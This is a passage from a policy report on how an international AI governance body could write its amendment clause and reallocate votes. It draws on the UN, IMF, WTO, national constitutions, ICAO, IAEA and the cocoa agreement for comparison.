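China's position is harder to improve by reallocating equity. Even if it bought all 23% of the equity for sale in Forethought's project, it would have only about 24% of the votes, not enough to block a major decision alone. It would have to stop training its largest models and rely on other countries to decide how to use AGI. If the founders want China to give up its own project, a veto over deployment would probably matter more to it than a larger share of the profits.

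## Writing the amendment clause: treaties and constitutions compared

How long a distribution of votes lasts depends on the charter's amendment clause. Under the draft treaty against superintelligence, the United States and China could rewrite every rule without the other parties' agreement. Under the Council of Europe's AI convention, any one party can block an amendment by refusing to accept it. Most charters fall between these two.

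An amendment clause must specify who may propose a change, what majority adopts it, and which members must then ratify it, meaning accept it through their own legal procedures. It must also specify whether the change binds members that refuse it, and whether some provisions are entrenched, so that changing them requires more agreement than changing the rest.

### Three treaties

| | UN Charter | IMF Articles of Agreement | WTO Agreement |
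|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | A member in the General Assembly, or a review conference | A member, a governor or the Executive Board | A member, or a trade council for the agreements it oversees |
| Who adopts | Two thirds of all members | The Board of Governors | All by consensus for 90 days, then two thirds of members |
| Who must ratify | Two thirds of members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council | Three fifths of members with 85% of the votes | Two thirds of members for most provisions |
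| Does it bind members that refuse? | Yes | Yes | Only if it leaves rights and obligations unchanged |
| What needs every member's consent | Nothing | The right to withdraw, the rule that no quota changes without that member's consent, and a rule on currency values | The rules on decisions and amendments, and the main rules on tariffs and equal treatment |

Under Article 108 of the UN Charter, an amendment needs the votes of 129 of the 193 members and then ratification by 129 members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. The permanent members cannot stop the General Assembly from adopting an amendment, but any one of them can keep it from taking effect by withholding ratification indefinitely. Article 109 adds a second route, a conference to review the Charter, which two thirds of the Assembly and any nine members of the Security Council can call without facing a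 veto. The conference's proposals need the same ratifications, so any permanent member can still block them.

For an IMF amendment to take effect, 115 of the 191 members must accept it, and they must hold 85% of the votes. The vote requirement was harder to meet for the amendment that tripled basic votes. The IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendments of the Articles of Agreement* lists 117 acceptances between September 2008 and February 2011, four more than the rule required at the time, from members with 85.04% of the votes. The last acceptance was the Czech Republic's, and without its 0.38% the total would have fallen short. The amendment then bound about 70 members that had not accepted it.

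In the WTO, an amendment that alters members' rights and obligations takes effect once two thirds of members (111 of 166) have accepted it, but it binds only members that have accepted it. However, under Article X of the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, three quarters of the members can decide that a member that still refuses may leave, or may stay only with the ministerial conference's consent.

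### Five federations

| Constitution | Who adopts the text | Who must then agree | What is harder to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Two thirds of both houses of Congress, or a convention that two thirds of the states request | Three quarters of the states | A state's equal vote in the Senate |
| Canada | Both federal houses | Seven of ten provinces with half the people | A list that needs every province |
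| Australia | An absolute majority in both houses, as a rule | Voters nationally and in four of six states | A state's share of seats or its minimum |
| Switzerland | Parliament, or citizens through a petition with 100,000 signatures | Voters nationally and in a majority of cantons | No guarantee of a canton's representation |
| Germany | Two thirds of the Bundestag and of the Bundesrat | Nobody else | The states' part in making laws, which no amendment may abolish |

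Germany's procedure is the quickest because the state governments, which sit in the Bundesrat, agree at the same time as the federal parliament. Germany has amended its constitution more than 60 times since 1949, while the United States has adopted 27 amendments since 1789. This is partly because the German text is much more detailed and so needs amending more often, but the lack of a ratification stage surely contributes too.

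Ratification can drag on without a deadline. The US Congress proposed the 27th Amendment in 1789, and the states finished ratifying it in 1992. *The Constitution Acts 1867 to 1982* (Government of Canada) allows a maximum of three years for amendments under the seven-province rule. It also keeps the Senate from blocking its own reform. If the Senate has not approved an amendment after 180 days, the House of Commons can pass it again without the Senate's approval.

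Canada lets a province opt out of an amendment that takes away its powers. If the powers concern education or culture, the federal government must also compensate the province. But no province can opt out of an amendment on how many senators each one has. An AI body would need the same exception. A member could opt out of a new rule on testing models, but not out of a new distribution of votes, because a council cannot count the same ballot in two ways. A charter must therefore either let a majority impose new voting rules on everyone or give the members that would lose votes some way to block them.

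### How few people can block

A useful test of an amendment clause is the smallest share of the population that can block a change. The figures below use the 2020 census for the United States and the 2021 censuses for Canada and Australia, which have not yet published the counts from their 2026 censuses. The figures exclude the US capital, which has no vote on ratification, and the Canadian territories.

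| Rule | Smallest group able to block | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| US: 38 of 50 states | The 13 smallest states, from Wyoming to Idaho | 4.4% |
| Canada: seven of ten provinces with half the people | The four Atlantic provinces | 6.5% |
| Australia: a national majority and four of six states | Tasmania, South Australia and Western Australia | 19.7% |

Australia asks voters instead of legislatures, so a proposal fails in a state if half the people voting there reject it. About 10% of the country's voters could block a change if they lived in the right states. The other two figures also shrink, to roughly 2% and 3%, because half of a legislature can prevent approval. Voters in Australia's territories count only towards the national total, and they have taken part only since the 1977 change that Founding Docs describes.

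These are the worst cases. The 13 smallest American states include Vermont and Hawaii as well as Wyoming and Idaho, and these four rarely agree on anything controversial. In practice, a blocking group will usually be larger and form around a shared interest rather than size.

Canada's population requirement adds a second way to block. Ontario can stop an amendment together with Quebec, British Columbia or Alberta, because each of those pairs has more than half the people (with Alberta, just 50.1%). Since 1996, an ordinary federal law has also barred ministers from proposing most amendments of this kind without the consent of Ontario, Quebec, British Columbia, and, in each of the Prairie and Atlantic regions, at least two provinces with half the region's population. New Brunswick and Newfoundland and Labrador, which together have 3.5% of Canada's population, can now block. Parliament made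 amendments harder to pass without amending the constitution, and an AI body's largest members could do the same by passing laws at home on when their delegates may vote yes.

Worldwide, the gap between share of states and share of population is far wider. Any 65 UN members can block a Charter amendment, and the 65 least populous have about 1% of the world's people.

### The same formulas in the example body

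The next table applies several of these rules to the six members. Under the IMF formula with a base of five, they have 44, 18, 15, 11, 7 and 5 votes.

| Members that must ratify | Who can block alone | Smallest population able to block | Smallest population able to amend |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | Everyone | 0.4% (F) | 100% |
| Five of six | Nobody | 4% (E, F) | 44% (all but A) |
| Four of six | Nobody | 12% (D, E, F) | 26% (C, D, E, F) |
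| Four with half the people | A | 12% (D, E, F) | 68% (A, D, E, F) |
| Four with 40% of the people | Nobody | 12% (D, E, F) | 40.4% (B, C, D, F) |
| Three fifths of members with 85% of the votes | A and B | 8.4% (D, F) | 86% (all but C) |

Requiring five ratifications lets E and F together block a change backed by governments representing 96% of the people, even though the threshold looks moderate. Requiring four ratifications from members with at least half the people, roughly as Canada's formula does, gives A a veto, because the other five members have only 44% of the people. No Canadian province has a veto under that formula, because none has half the people. Since the same formula can create a veto in one organisation but not in another, drafters who copy one should first test it on their own membership.

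Lowering the population requirement to 40% removes A's veto, though A could still block with B, C or D.

 

### Representation behind its own lock

The rules on seats and votes are often harder to amend than the rest of the text, and the extra consent usually has to come from the members those rules favour.

Article V of the U.S. Constitution, as published by the National Archives, says that no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. Wyoming, with 0.17% of the population, could therefore block the loss of its equal vote even if the other 49 states agreed to it. Section 128 of Australia's constitution, reprinted by the Parliamentary Education Office, bars any reduction in a state's share of seats, or in its minimum number of representatives, unless most of the people voting in that state approve. Tasmania therefore can't lose any of its five guaranteed seats unless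 most of those voting there agree.

Canada's constitution makes a province's minimum number of seats in the House of Commons harder to change than its number of senators, on which that minimum is based. Seven provinces with half the population can change how many senators a province has, but every province must agree to change the rule that none may have fewer members in the Commons than it had senators in 1982. Seven such provinces could therefore take away Prince Edward Island's four senators, but the province would still be entitled to four Commons seats.

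The WTO's decision-making rules in Article IX and its amendment clause in Article X can be changed only if all 166 members agree. The IMF cannot change a member's quota without that member's consent, but the member's share of the votes can still fall if other members' quotas rise.

Founders who want such a lock to hold must also protect the clause that creates it. Canada and the WTO do this by including their amendment rules among the provisions that can be changed only with everyone's consent. Article V of the US Constitution doesn't protect itself in this way, and some American lawyers have argued that a first amendment could delete the guarantee of equal votes in the Senate and a second could then change the Senate. On a literal reading, the IMF's list of protected provisions also omits its own amendment clause.

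A clause that protects members' votes from amendment does not protect the powers of the organ in which they vote. The American guarantee would not prevent an amendment that left every state with two senators but moved most of the Senate's powers to the House. In an AI body, the large members could leave F's votes in the assembly untouched but transfer decisions on inspections to a council where F has no seat. A guarantee for small members should therefore cover both their votes and the list of decisions that the assembly takes.

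A floor on votes needs no special protection if enough members benefit from it to block its removal. Suppose that four members with half the population can amend the charter, and that only E and F are guaranteed a minimum of five votes each. A, B, C and D would all gain votes by abolishing the minimum, and together they could do it. If every member instead has a base of five votes, only A and B would gain from removing it, and they would need two more members to pass the amendment. The IMF's basic votes are safe for a similar reason, since they raise the vote shares of well over 100 members and 77 can block an amendment. Founders who choose a base can therefore often do without an individual veto, but those who guarantee a minimum to one or two members probably need one.

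### Why small members ask for a lock, and what it costs

The case for entrenchment is that a promise of votes means little if the large members can withdraw it later. At the American convention of 1787, Delaware's delegates had instructions not to give up the states' equal votes. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Prohibition on Amendment*, Roger Sherman of Connecticut warned two days before the convention ended that three quarters of the states might abolish particular states or end their equality in the Senate. The delegates rejected his proposal for a guarantee, then his motion to drop Article V altogether. Gouverneur Morris then proposed the wording they adopted.

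This shows that small states wanted their equal votes protected from amendment, but not that they would have stayed out without that guarantee. The delegates had settled on equal votes in July and added the guarantee only at the last moment. The large states gave up little by granting it, which is one reason founders agree to such clauses so readily.

When a reform is later proposed, the members whose consent it needs are the ones that would lose by it. They have no reason to agree, even if everyone accepts that the original justification has gone. The WTO inherited its consensus practice from a trade agreement that had 23 founding parties in 1947. It now has 166 members, and Hoda, in *The consensus hurdle in WTO*, attributes the slow progress in trade negotiations since 2008 mainly to the difficulty of reaching consensus among such different economies.

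In an AI body, entrenching the voting power of the largest members is more dangerous than entrenching that of small ones. A floor for F would distort votes slightly for as long as it lasted, but a permanent veto for today's leading state would have the same fault as the permanent seats on the Security Council. The argument for protecting small members therefore does not extend to every founding vote share. A charter can entrench a modest floor and let a large majority change the rest of the distribution.

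Protection from amendment can also be temporary. Article V of the US Constitution barred amendments to the clauses on the slave trade and direct taxes, but only until 1808. The same device could protect a concession that a leading state demands at the founding, without binding members that join a generation later.

Bundling amendments can extend a strict approval requirement to provisions that would not otherwise need it. The Common Fund for Commodities (2026) put all its recommended amendments into a single decision. Because part of the package needed acceptance by every member, the whole package did. Separate votes would let uncontroversial changes go ahead while members argued about those that needed every member's acceptance.

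### The WTO dispute over changing consensus without an amendment

In 2026 several WTO members tried to loosen the consensus rule without going through an amendment that any opponent could block. In *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO*, Naidu (2026) examines what treaty changes each proposal would require and by which route they could be made. The table summarizes the main findings and lists the number of members each route requires.

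| Proposal | Made by | Legal route | Members needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote when consensus fails | Australia | None, on Australia's reading | A majority of votes cast |
| Apply a lighter test to procedural decisions | Australia, EU | Amendment of Article IX, or a disputed interpretation | 166, or 125 |
| Let members enter reservations to decisions | Australia | Amendment of an ordinary provision | 111 |
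| Admit agreements among some members once they cover enough trade | Argentina, United States | Amendment of Article X | 166 |
| Run such agreements outside the WTO first | United States | None | Only those taking part |

Naidu works for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, many of which defend the present rule. But Naidu's central legal point is hard to dispute, because the treaty lists Articles IX and X among the provisions that can be amended only if every member accepts the change. Two thirds of the members could submit an amendment to either article for ratification, and a single refusal would still keep it from taking effect.

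The most tempting way around this is a binding interpretation of the treaty, which three quarters of the members can adopt. Australia suggests that they could read "consensus" differently for procedural matters, so that a decision would pass unless an important part of the interests concerned remained opposed. However, the treaty defines consensus as the absence of any formal objection, and it bars interpretations that would undermine the amendment clause, as replacing that definition probably would.

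Australia's argument about voting is stronger. Article IX provides that a matter on which members cannot reach consensus "shall be decided by voting". The African group and the African, Caribbean and Pacific group reply that three quarters of a century of practice has made consensus the actual rule. The text favours Australia on ordinary decisions. But the voting provision does not cover agreements among only some members, which the WTO can admit "exclusively by consensus". The General Council considered one such agreement, on electronic commerce, twice in 2025 and failed to reach consensus both times.

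Argentina would require a member that objects to such an agreement to give written reasons, cite a vital national interest and prove its case. Switzerland would have members promise not to block a decision that neither affects their interests nor obliges them to do anything. Such a promise needs no amendment if members keep their formal right to object, but then nobody can enforce it.

Even a change in practice can shift power. Under a silence procedure, a proposal passes unless a member objects before a deadline. Every member formally keeps its veto, but Naidu points out that a small delegation might miss the deadline and so consent by accident. An AI body that used this procedure should give members ample notice and should not use it to change seats or votes.

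The opponents also want control over the reform talks. Congo proposed a working group whose chair and reports would both need consensus, so a few members could stall a proposal before it reached a vote. The African group is more flexible about deadlocks. South Centre's *MC14 Mapping of WTO Reform Submissions* (2026) records that the group rejects "consensus minus one" and any weighting by market share, but would consider mediation and referring disputes to capitals.

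Most members appear to support keeping consensus. Kanth, reporting for the Third World Network from participants' accounts, found that a majority sharply rejected any change to it. The exceptions were a group of developed and middle-income countries that includes China. If that count is right, a proposal for more voting would be defeated if members voted on it. Members' positions are not entirely consistent, though. Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up as it ought to be* (2026) notes that the African, Caribbean and Pacific group is entirely critical of agreements among only some members, although two thirds of the group have joined the one on investment.

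In October members were still discussing how to organise the talks, according to the WTO (2026), and they planned another session for 9 December. They hope for some result at the ministerial conference due in 2028.

WAICO's agreement also provides for consensus first, with voting as a fallback. If its members never voted in its first decades, a state about to lose a vote could argue, as the African group does now, that the practice of consensus had replaced the written voting rule. A charter can prevent this by setting the number of days after which any member may call a vote, and by stating that disuse does not cancel the right to hold one.

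## What happened when organisations tried to reallocate seats and votes

Similar amendment clauses have produced very different results. ICAO and the IAEA both need two thirds of their members to ratify a larger council. ICAO's members adopted such an amendment in 2016 and completed it in June 2026. The IAEA's members adopted theirs in 1999 and are still about 50 ratifications short.

| Reform | Adopted | In force | Consent required | Position in 2026 |
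|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council, 11 to 15 seats | December 1963 | August 1965 | Two thirds of members, including all five permanent ones | Complete |
| IAEA Board, 35 to 43 seats | October 1999 | No | Two thirds of members (now 120) and an agreed list of regions | 70 acceptances by April |
| IMF quotas and board | December 2010 | January 2016 | Three fifths of members with 85% of the votes | Complete |
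| Common Fund for Commodities, general revision | December 2014 | January 2026 | Every member | Complete |
| ICAO Council, 36 to 40 seats | October 2016 | June 2026 | 128 members | Complete |
| International Maritime Organization Council, 40 to 52 seats | December 2021 | No | Two thirds of members (117 at adoption) | 35 acceptances by April |
| IMF quotas, 16th review | December 2023 | No | Members with 85% of quotas | Still waiting in mid-October |

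### The Security Council before and after 1965

By the end of 1963 the UN had 113 members, up from 51 at its founding. Many of the new members were African and Asian states with little chance of a Security Council seat. The General Assembly voted by 97 to 11, with four abstentions, to add four elected seats to the Council. Of the permanent members, only China, then represented by the government in Taiwan, voted in favour. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and the United Kingdom and the United States abstained. Yet all five had ratified the amendment by the end of August 1965.

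One common explanation is that neither side in the Cold War wanted to antagonise the newly independent states. The amendment also did not change the permanent members' seats or vetoes, though it reduced their power somewhat. The number of votes needed to pass a decision rose from seven of 11 to nine of 15, so the five permanent members needed the support of four elected members instead of two.

The UN Security Council has not grown since 1965, although the UN now has 193 members. Three rival plans circulated in 2005. Brazil, Germany, India and Japan proposed six new permanent seats and four elected ones. The African Union also wanted six new permanent seats, with vetoes, and five elected ones. A group that included Italy and Pakistan would have added only elected seats. None of the plans came to a vote, and negotiations that began in 2009 have not produced an amendment.

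All three plans would have added seats without taking any away. The dispute was mainly about permanent seats, which give a state a lasting advantage over its neighbours. Pakistan would not lose a seat if India gained a permanent one, but it would fall behind its main rival.

### The IMF's 2010 package and its latest review

The IMF's 2010 package doubled total quotas and moved about six percentage points of quota share to emerging and under-represented economies. China's quota share rose from sixth largest to third. The package also included an amendment under which members would elect all executive directors. Previously, the five largest members had appointed their own. Governors hoped to complete the package by October 2012.

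The IMF's 2010 quota increases needed consent only from members with 70% of quotas, so the United States could not have blocked them alone. But the reform package made them conditional on amending the IMF's Articles of Agreement, which required 85% of the votes and therefore US support. By 2015, more than 140 members had accepted the amendment, but they held only about 77% of the votes. The US Congress approved the package that December, and it took effect in January 2016.

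The American delay arose because Congress had to agree. Under the US law reprinted in PolicyRisk's *Quota increase*, the American governor may consent to an extra 40.9 billion SDRs, exactly the increase the United States received under the 2010 package, only as far as Congress has already provided the money. A loss of power does not explain the delay, because the US share of votes fell by only about 0.2 percentage points and the country kept its veto.

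The IMF's latest quota review would raise every member's quota by half, which would keep voting shares unchanged, according to the Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*. The increase still needs consent from members with 85% of quotas (IMF 2025). The United States has 17.4%, so it can hold up the increase alone. By the end of October 2024, 42 members with 36.65% of quotas had consented.

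In April 2026 the IMF's managing director said she was optimistic that the US Congress would approve the quota increase (Fitzgerald, *US Treasury's Bessent repeats calls for IMF and World Bank to drop*, 2026). The next month the IMF gave members another six months, until 15 November, to consent to it (IMF, *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas*, 2026). The IMF's steering committee was still calling for faster implementation on 17 October (PressAfrik, *Dette, conflits et choc de prix*, 2026).

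IMF members have left the redistribution of quota shares for a later review, but in spring 2026 they agreed on principles to guide it. *How Quiet Reform May Reshape IMF's Leadership Selection Process* (Ekeghe, 2026) describes these as a possible breakthrough because they also call for an open, merit-based choice of managing director, a post that has by convention gone to a European. The principles needed no ratification, but they do not change any member's share of the votes.

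### Larger councils that few states hurried to ratify

Ecuador deposited the 128th ratification of ICAO's amendment on 12 June 2026, and the amendment took effect at once, according to ICAO. The states that won the four new seats in November will serve only until the next regular election, in 2028 (ATC News' *Ethiopia, Indonesia, Oman and Türkiye elected to ICAO Council*, 2026). ICAO's members had adopted the amendment in 2016, the year before Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. An AI body that took ten years to change its council would be responding to a distribution of power that no longer existed.

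ICAO's *Administrative Package for Ratification of the Protocol Amending Article 50 (A)* lists four earlier enlargements. The first two were much faster.

| Seats on ICAO's Council | Adopted | In force | Ratifications needed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 to 27 | 1961 | 1962 | 56 | 1 year 1 month |
| 27 to 30 | 1971 | 1973 | 80 | 1 year 10 months |
| 30 to 33 | 1974 | 1980 | 86 | 5 years 4 months |
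| 33 to 36 | 1990 | 2002 | 108 | 12 years 1 month |
| 36 to 40 | 2016 | 2026 | 128 | 9 years 8 months |

Part of the reason is that more states now have to ratify, and that each gains very little from the change. In 2016 about 155 members were outside the Council, so four more seats raised the average outsider's chance of a place by less than three percentage points. A government can support the change and still give it low priority in parliament for years.

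The IAEA has also enlarged its Board before. An increase from 23 to 25 seats took 16 months in the early 1960s, and one from 25 to 34 took less than three years in the early 1970s. The 1999 amendment would add five designated seats and three elected ones. Unusually, it also cannot take effect until the Board and the General Conference each approve, by 90% of those voting, a list that assigns every member to a region.

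Mayhew traces this condition to a dispute over Israel. Arab states refused to have Israel placed in the Middle East and South Asia group before a peace settlement. In 1999 Slovenia proposed the 90% majority and a rule that any later change to the list would need consensus in the regions affected. The proposal won enough support for the amendment to pass, but it let a small minority stop the amendment from taking effect. The members have never adopted a list. Some governments told Mayhew that even a draft list would be too sensitive to exist, while others said there were several drafts.

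Ratifications of the amendment to Article VI of the IAEA's Statute have not kept up with the agency's growth in membership. Members made 41 of the 70 acceptances by the end of 2004 and only 29 in the 21 years since, according to the dates in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute*. Mayhew instead describes acceptances creeping up from a handful in the early 2000s. In August 2007 the amendment had 47 acceptances and needed 96, a shortfall of 49. It now has 70 and needs 120, the figure in the IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025), so the shortfall is 50.

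Fixing the number of acceptances required, as ICAO does, would have helped but would not have been enough. The IAEA had about 130 members in 1999, so a two-thirds target fixed then would have been 87 acceptances, 17 more than there have been so far.

The United States, Russia, China and India, which all have designated seats already, have not accepted the amendment. The states likely to benefit have also been slow to accept it. African governments had pressed for more seats for decades, but only ten of the 70 acceptances come from Africa, compared with 40 from Europe. Preparing a ratification takes legal staff and parliamentary time, and the IAEA now offers governments help with the legislation.

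The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, may be heading the same way. Its 2021 amendment would add 12 Council seats and lengthen members' terms. The IMO Assembly later set 2025 as the goal for entry into force. The United Nations' *Amendments to the Convention on the International Maritime Organization* lists 16 acceptances in 2023, eight in 2024 and four in 2025. The total in April 2026 was 35, compared with 34 for the IAEA's amendment after the same length of time.

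Only one of those 35 states, Congo, is African. China, Japan and the United States are not among them, nor are Liberia and Panama, which have two of the world's largest shipping registers. The current amendment could still succeed despite its slow progress, since the IMO's previous enlargement, from 32 to 40 seats, took nine years. But members would have to accept the amendment much faster than last year.

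### A unanimous reform that succeeded

The Common Fund for Commodities, which finances projects in countries that depend on raw materials, needed every member to accept its amendments, and every member did. The decision reprinted in the United Nations' *Agreement Establishing the Common Fund for Commodities* (2026) set them to take effect 13 months after adoption, in January 2016, but allowed the Fund's governing council to extend that period at any member's request. The amendments took effect exactly ten years late. Greece's parliament did not pass its ratifying law until October 2024, according to the parliament's official record.

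This case is better evidence about unanimity than about reallocating votes, because the package mostly modernised the Fund's purposes, finances and organisation. It suggests that requiring every member's consent can delay a reform even when no member is determined to stop it.

### Canada and Australia

Canada has twice failed to agree on a large constitutional reform. The Meech Lake Accord of 1987 would have recognised Quebec as a distinct society and given provinces a say in choosing senators. The prime minister and all ten premiers supported it. Some provisions needed approval from every province, and others had to pass within three years. Because the governments had combined them in one package, the whole accord had to meet both conditions.

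By the June 1990 deadline, eight provinces with about 94% of Canada's people had approved the accord. Newfoundland had withdrawn its approval after a change of government. In Manitoba, one legislator, Elijah Harper, objected that the accord ignored Indigenous peoples and refused the unanimous consent the legislature needed to vote in time.

Canada's Charlottetown Accord of 1992 would have given every province six senators. Ontario and Quebec would each have dropped from 24 to six, but each would have gained 18 seats in the House of Commons as compensation. Quebec would also have kept at least a quarter of the Commons seats permanently, whatever its population. In a national referendum, 54% of voters and six of the ten provinces rejected the accord. The accord covered many other subjects, so the result can't be read as a verdict on seats alone, but the guarantee for Quebec was unpopular in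 the west.

The federal government later tried to change the Senate without the provinces. It asked the Supreme Court whether Parliament could set fixed terms for senators and hold advisory elections to choose them. In 2014 the court answered that both changes needed the consent of seven provinces with half the population, and that abolishing the Senate needed all ten. By contrast, Parliament had added a senator for the new territory of Nunavut in 1999 by ordinary law.

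Australians have voted on 45 proposed constitutional amendments and approved eight, the last three of them in 1977. Of the 37 that failed, 32 did not win a national majority, so the further requirement for a majority in four of the six states was decisive in only five cases. One of the five was a 1977 proposal to hold elections for both houses at the same time, which 62% of voters supported but only three states approved.

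One of the failed proposals, in 1967, would have let Parliament enlarge the House of Representatives without a matching increase in the Senate. Both main parties supported it, but only 40% of voters did, after opponents campaigned against having more politicians. Governments may find it easy to agree to add seats, but voters can be hard to persuade.

### Difficult rules or habits of amendment

Donald Lutz, an American political scientist, tried to measure how much amendment rules matter in *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment* (1994). He scored each step of a procedure, such as a two-thirds vote or a referendum, by how much it seemed to reduce amendment in American states, then added up the scores for each country. The United States scored 5.10, Switzerland 4.75, Australia 4.65 and Germany 1.60. Lutz found that countries with higher scores amended their constitutions less often, and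 that longer constitutions changed more often.

Switzerland and Australia don't fit this pattern well. Their amendment procedures are almost equally difficult on Lutz's index, but Switzerland amended its constitution about 0.8 times a year and Australia less than 0.1 times.

Tom Ginsburg and James Melton offered another explanation in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2015). They found that the difficulty of a country's amendment rule did little to predict how often it amended its constitution, and that the rate at which it had amended its previous constitution was a better predictor. They call the underlying attitude "amendment culture", which ranges from treating amendment as routine to treating it as a last resort. However, a past amendment rate may also reflect lasting features of a country's politics, such as the number of parties, so it doesn't measure attitudes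 directly.

The international cases also give reason to doubt that formal rules explain whether an amendment succeeds. The Common Fund needed unanimity and completed its amendment in 11 years, while the IAEA has not reached the required two thirds in 27. The UN amended its Charter three times between 1965 and 1973 but has not done so since, although the ratification requirement is the same. Past success with amendments does not explain the results either. ICAO, the IAEA and the IMO had each enlarged their councils at least three times before their latest attempts, and only ICAO has completed the latest one.

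A new AI body would have no amendment history to go by. Its founders can choose the amendment rule but not how willing members will be to use it, so they should not assume that a moderate threshold will make later reform likely.

### Pressure from competitors

Phillip Lipscy argues in *Renegotiating the World Order* (2017) that organisations adjust sooner when dissatisfied members can turn to alternatives. Development lending has many providers, so a rising country that is under-represented at the World Bank can fund a regional bank or lend directly. Emergency lending to governments has fewer, because it needs a very large pool of money and works best when most countries contribute. Lipscy therefore expects the World Bank to redistribute votes faster than the IMF, although the two have nearly the same members.

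Japan and China both moved up the rankings at the World Bank before they did at the IMF. Japan became the World Bank's second-largest shareholder in 1984 but did not reach second place at the IMF until the early 1990s. China also rose to third place at the World Bank first, under a reform that members agreed in 2010. Some of the difference could come from the voting thresholds, since a capital increase at the World Bank needs three quarters of the votes, while a change to IMF quotas needs 85%.

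Competition from a new institution may also have helped the IMF's 2010 package pass Congress. China founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank while Congress was delaying the package, and the bank's treaty took effect a week after Congress approved the package. However, the bank competes mainly with the World Bank, and there is no proof that it changed votes in Congress.

Lipscy's argument also fits the slow changes at ICAO, the IAEA and the IMO, which have no serious rivals, but it can't explain why ICAO finished first. For AI, the argument implies that advisory bodies will face more pressure to adjust than enforcement bodies. Governments can easily create another forum for advice, and WAICO already exists alongside the UN's panel. A body that inspected data centres worldwide would be much harder to replace, so its under-represented members would have less leverage.

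### Adding seats or taking them away

A simpler explanation is that members agree to create new seats more easily than to give up old ones. Most of the proposals that would have taken seats away failed, including the Charlottetown Accord and the Cambridge Compromise for the European Parliament. The IMF did reduce some members' shares in 2010, but it also doubled total quotas, so most governments whose share fell could still report a larger quota.

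Enlargement still redistributes power, since shares always add up to 100%. Suppose the example body, where each member has five base votes, gives B nine extra votes without taking any from other members. B's share rises from 18% to about 25%. A keeps all 44 of its votes, but its share falls from 44% to 40%. A government may accept this more readily if it judges its power by its number of votes rather than its share.

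This explanation accounts better for whether members adopt a reform than for whether they complete it. The IMF's redistribution took just over five years, while ICAO took almost ten to add four seats. The IMF's latest review has stalled even though it takes no voting share from any member. Once members have adopted a change, its completion seems to depend more on how many states must ratify it and whether any one state's ratification is indispensable.

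Enlargement also has drawbacks, which grow with each round. Mayhew reports that in the 1980s the United States warned that an IAEA Board of 44 would find consensus harder, cost more and start to behave like a legislature. Italy, Belgium, Portugal, Spain and Sweden replied that a larger Board would be more transparent and would satisfy regions that felt excluded. Both sides had a point, but a council that settles every dispute by adding seats will eventually be too large to do its job.

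Combining reforms into a package may affect their chances as much as enlargement does. The IMF tied its quota increases to an amendment that was harder to pass, the IAEA tied its new seats to a list of regions, and Canada tied provisions that needed unanimous consent to ones with a deadline. In all three cases, the added condition delayed or stopped changes that might otherwise have passed. ICAO put the changes to its Council and its technical commission in separate treaties, so that neither could hold up the other. But governments often combine reforms because no single part has enough support, so these reforms might have been slow anyway.

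### Reforms that nobody proposed

There are too few cases to separate the explanations statistically. The early enlargements had fewer states to ratify them, happened during decolonisation and added seats for new members, so any of these factors could explain their speed. The organisations also share many members, and a government that is slow to ratify one amendment will probably be slow with the others.

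A more serious problem is that governments rarely propose reforms they expect to fail. None of the three Security Council plans of 2005 would have removed a permanent member, because that member could have refused to ratify its own removal. Reforms that are never proposed leave no record of votes or ratifications, so counting only failed amendments makes it look easier to take power from a protected member than it is.

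## Building in revision without a formal amendment

ICAO's members took almost ten years to add four council seats because 128 governments had to ratify the change. A charter can avoid such delays by including a way to change seats or votes without ratification. These methods differ mainly in what happens when members can't agree.

| Device | Example | If members cannot agree |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic recalculation | Cocoa Agreement, US House of Representatives | The new figures apply anyway |
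| Scheduled review | IMF quotas | Nothing changes |
| Tacit acceptance | Maritime safety rules | An adopted change takes effect unless enough members object |
| Adjustment by special majority | Montreal Protocol | Nothing changes |
| Provisional charter | Intelsat's interim agreement | The charter decides whether the old rules continue or lapse |
| New founding | Cocoa Agreement of 2026 | Willing members start again without the others |

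### Votes that follow the cocoa trade

The International Cocoa Organization (ICCO) brings together countries that export and import cocoa. Under its *International Cocoa Agreement 2026* (2026), exporters share 1,000 votes and importers share another 1,000. The organisation recalculates the exporters' votes every year in four steps.

1. Each exporter gets five basic votes.
2. The remaining votes go to exporters in proportion to their average net exports over the last three years with published data.
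3. No exporter may keep more than 400 votes.
4. Any votes above 400 go to the other exporters by the same formula.

Importers' votes follow their average imports, with a minimum of five votes instead of a base.

In October 2025 there were 23 exporting members with five basic votes each, which left 885 of the 1,000 votes to be divided by exports. Côte d'Ivoire had 46.6% of these members' exports between 2021/22 and 2023/24, which would give it 413 of the 885 votes and, with its basic votes, 418 in all. The cap reduces this to 400. The other 22 members keep their 110 basic votes and share the remaining 490 by exports. The table compares these results with the official votes, which come from the annexes to the 2026 agreement and to the Council of the European Union's *International Cocoa Agreement, 2010, as amended, 2022* (2026).

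| Exporter | Calculated, before the cap | Calculated, after the cap | Official, October 2021 | Official, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Côte d'Ivoire | 418 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Ghana | 139 | 144 | 202 | 169 |
| Ecuador | 94 | 98 | 79 | 95 |
| Nigeria | 79 | 82 | 68 | 75 |
| Cameroon | 66 | 69 | 75 | 64 |

Ghana lost 33 votes in four years and Ecuador gained 16, without any government having to ratify the change. But the formula reacts slowly. Ghana's exports fell by almost a third between 2021/22 and 2023/24, yet the country still had 169 votes in October 2025, apparently because the official calculation used an average that ended a year earlier.

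Even with the cap, Côte d'Ivoire can block a decision alone with its 400 votes, because when consensus fails, a decision needs two thirds of the votes cast by exporters and two thirds of those cast by importers. The cap doesn't apply to the EU, which had 947 of the importers' votes in 2025, or to countries that register as a group. A member can also cast another member's votes as a proxy, and these don't count towards its own limit. An AI charter with a cap would need to close these gaps to stop allied states from combining their votes to exceed it.

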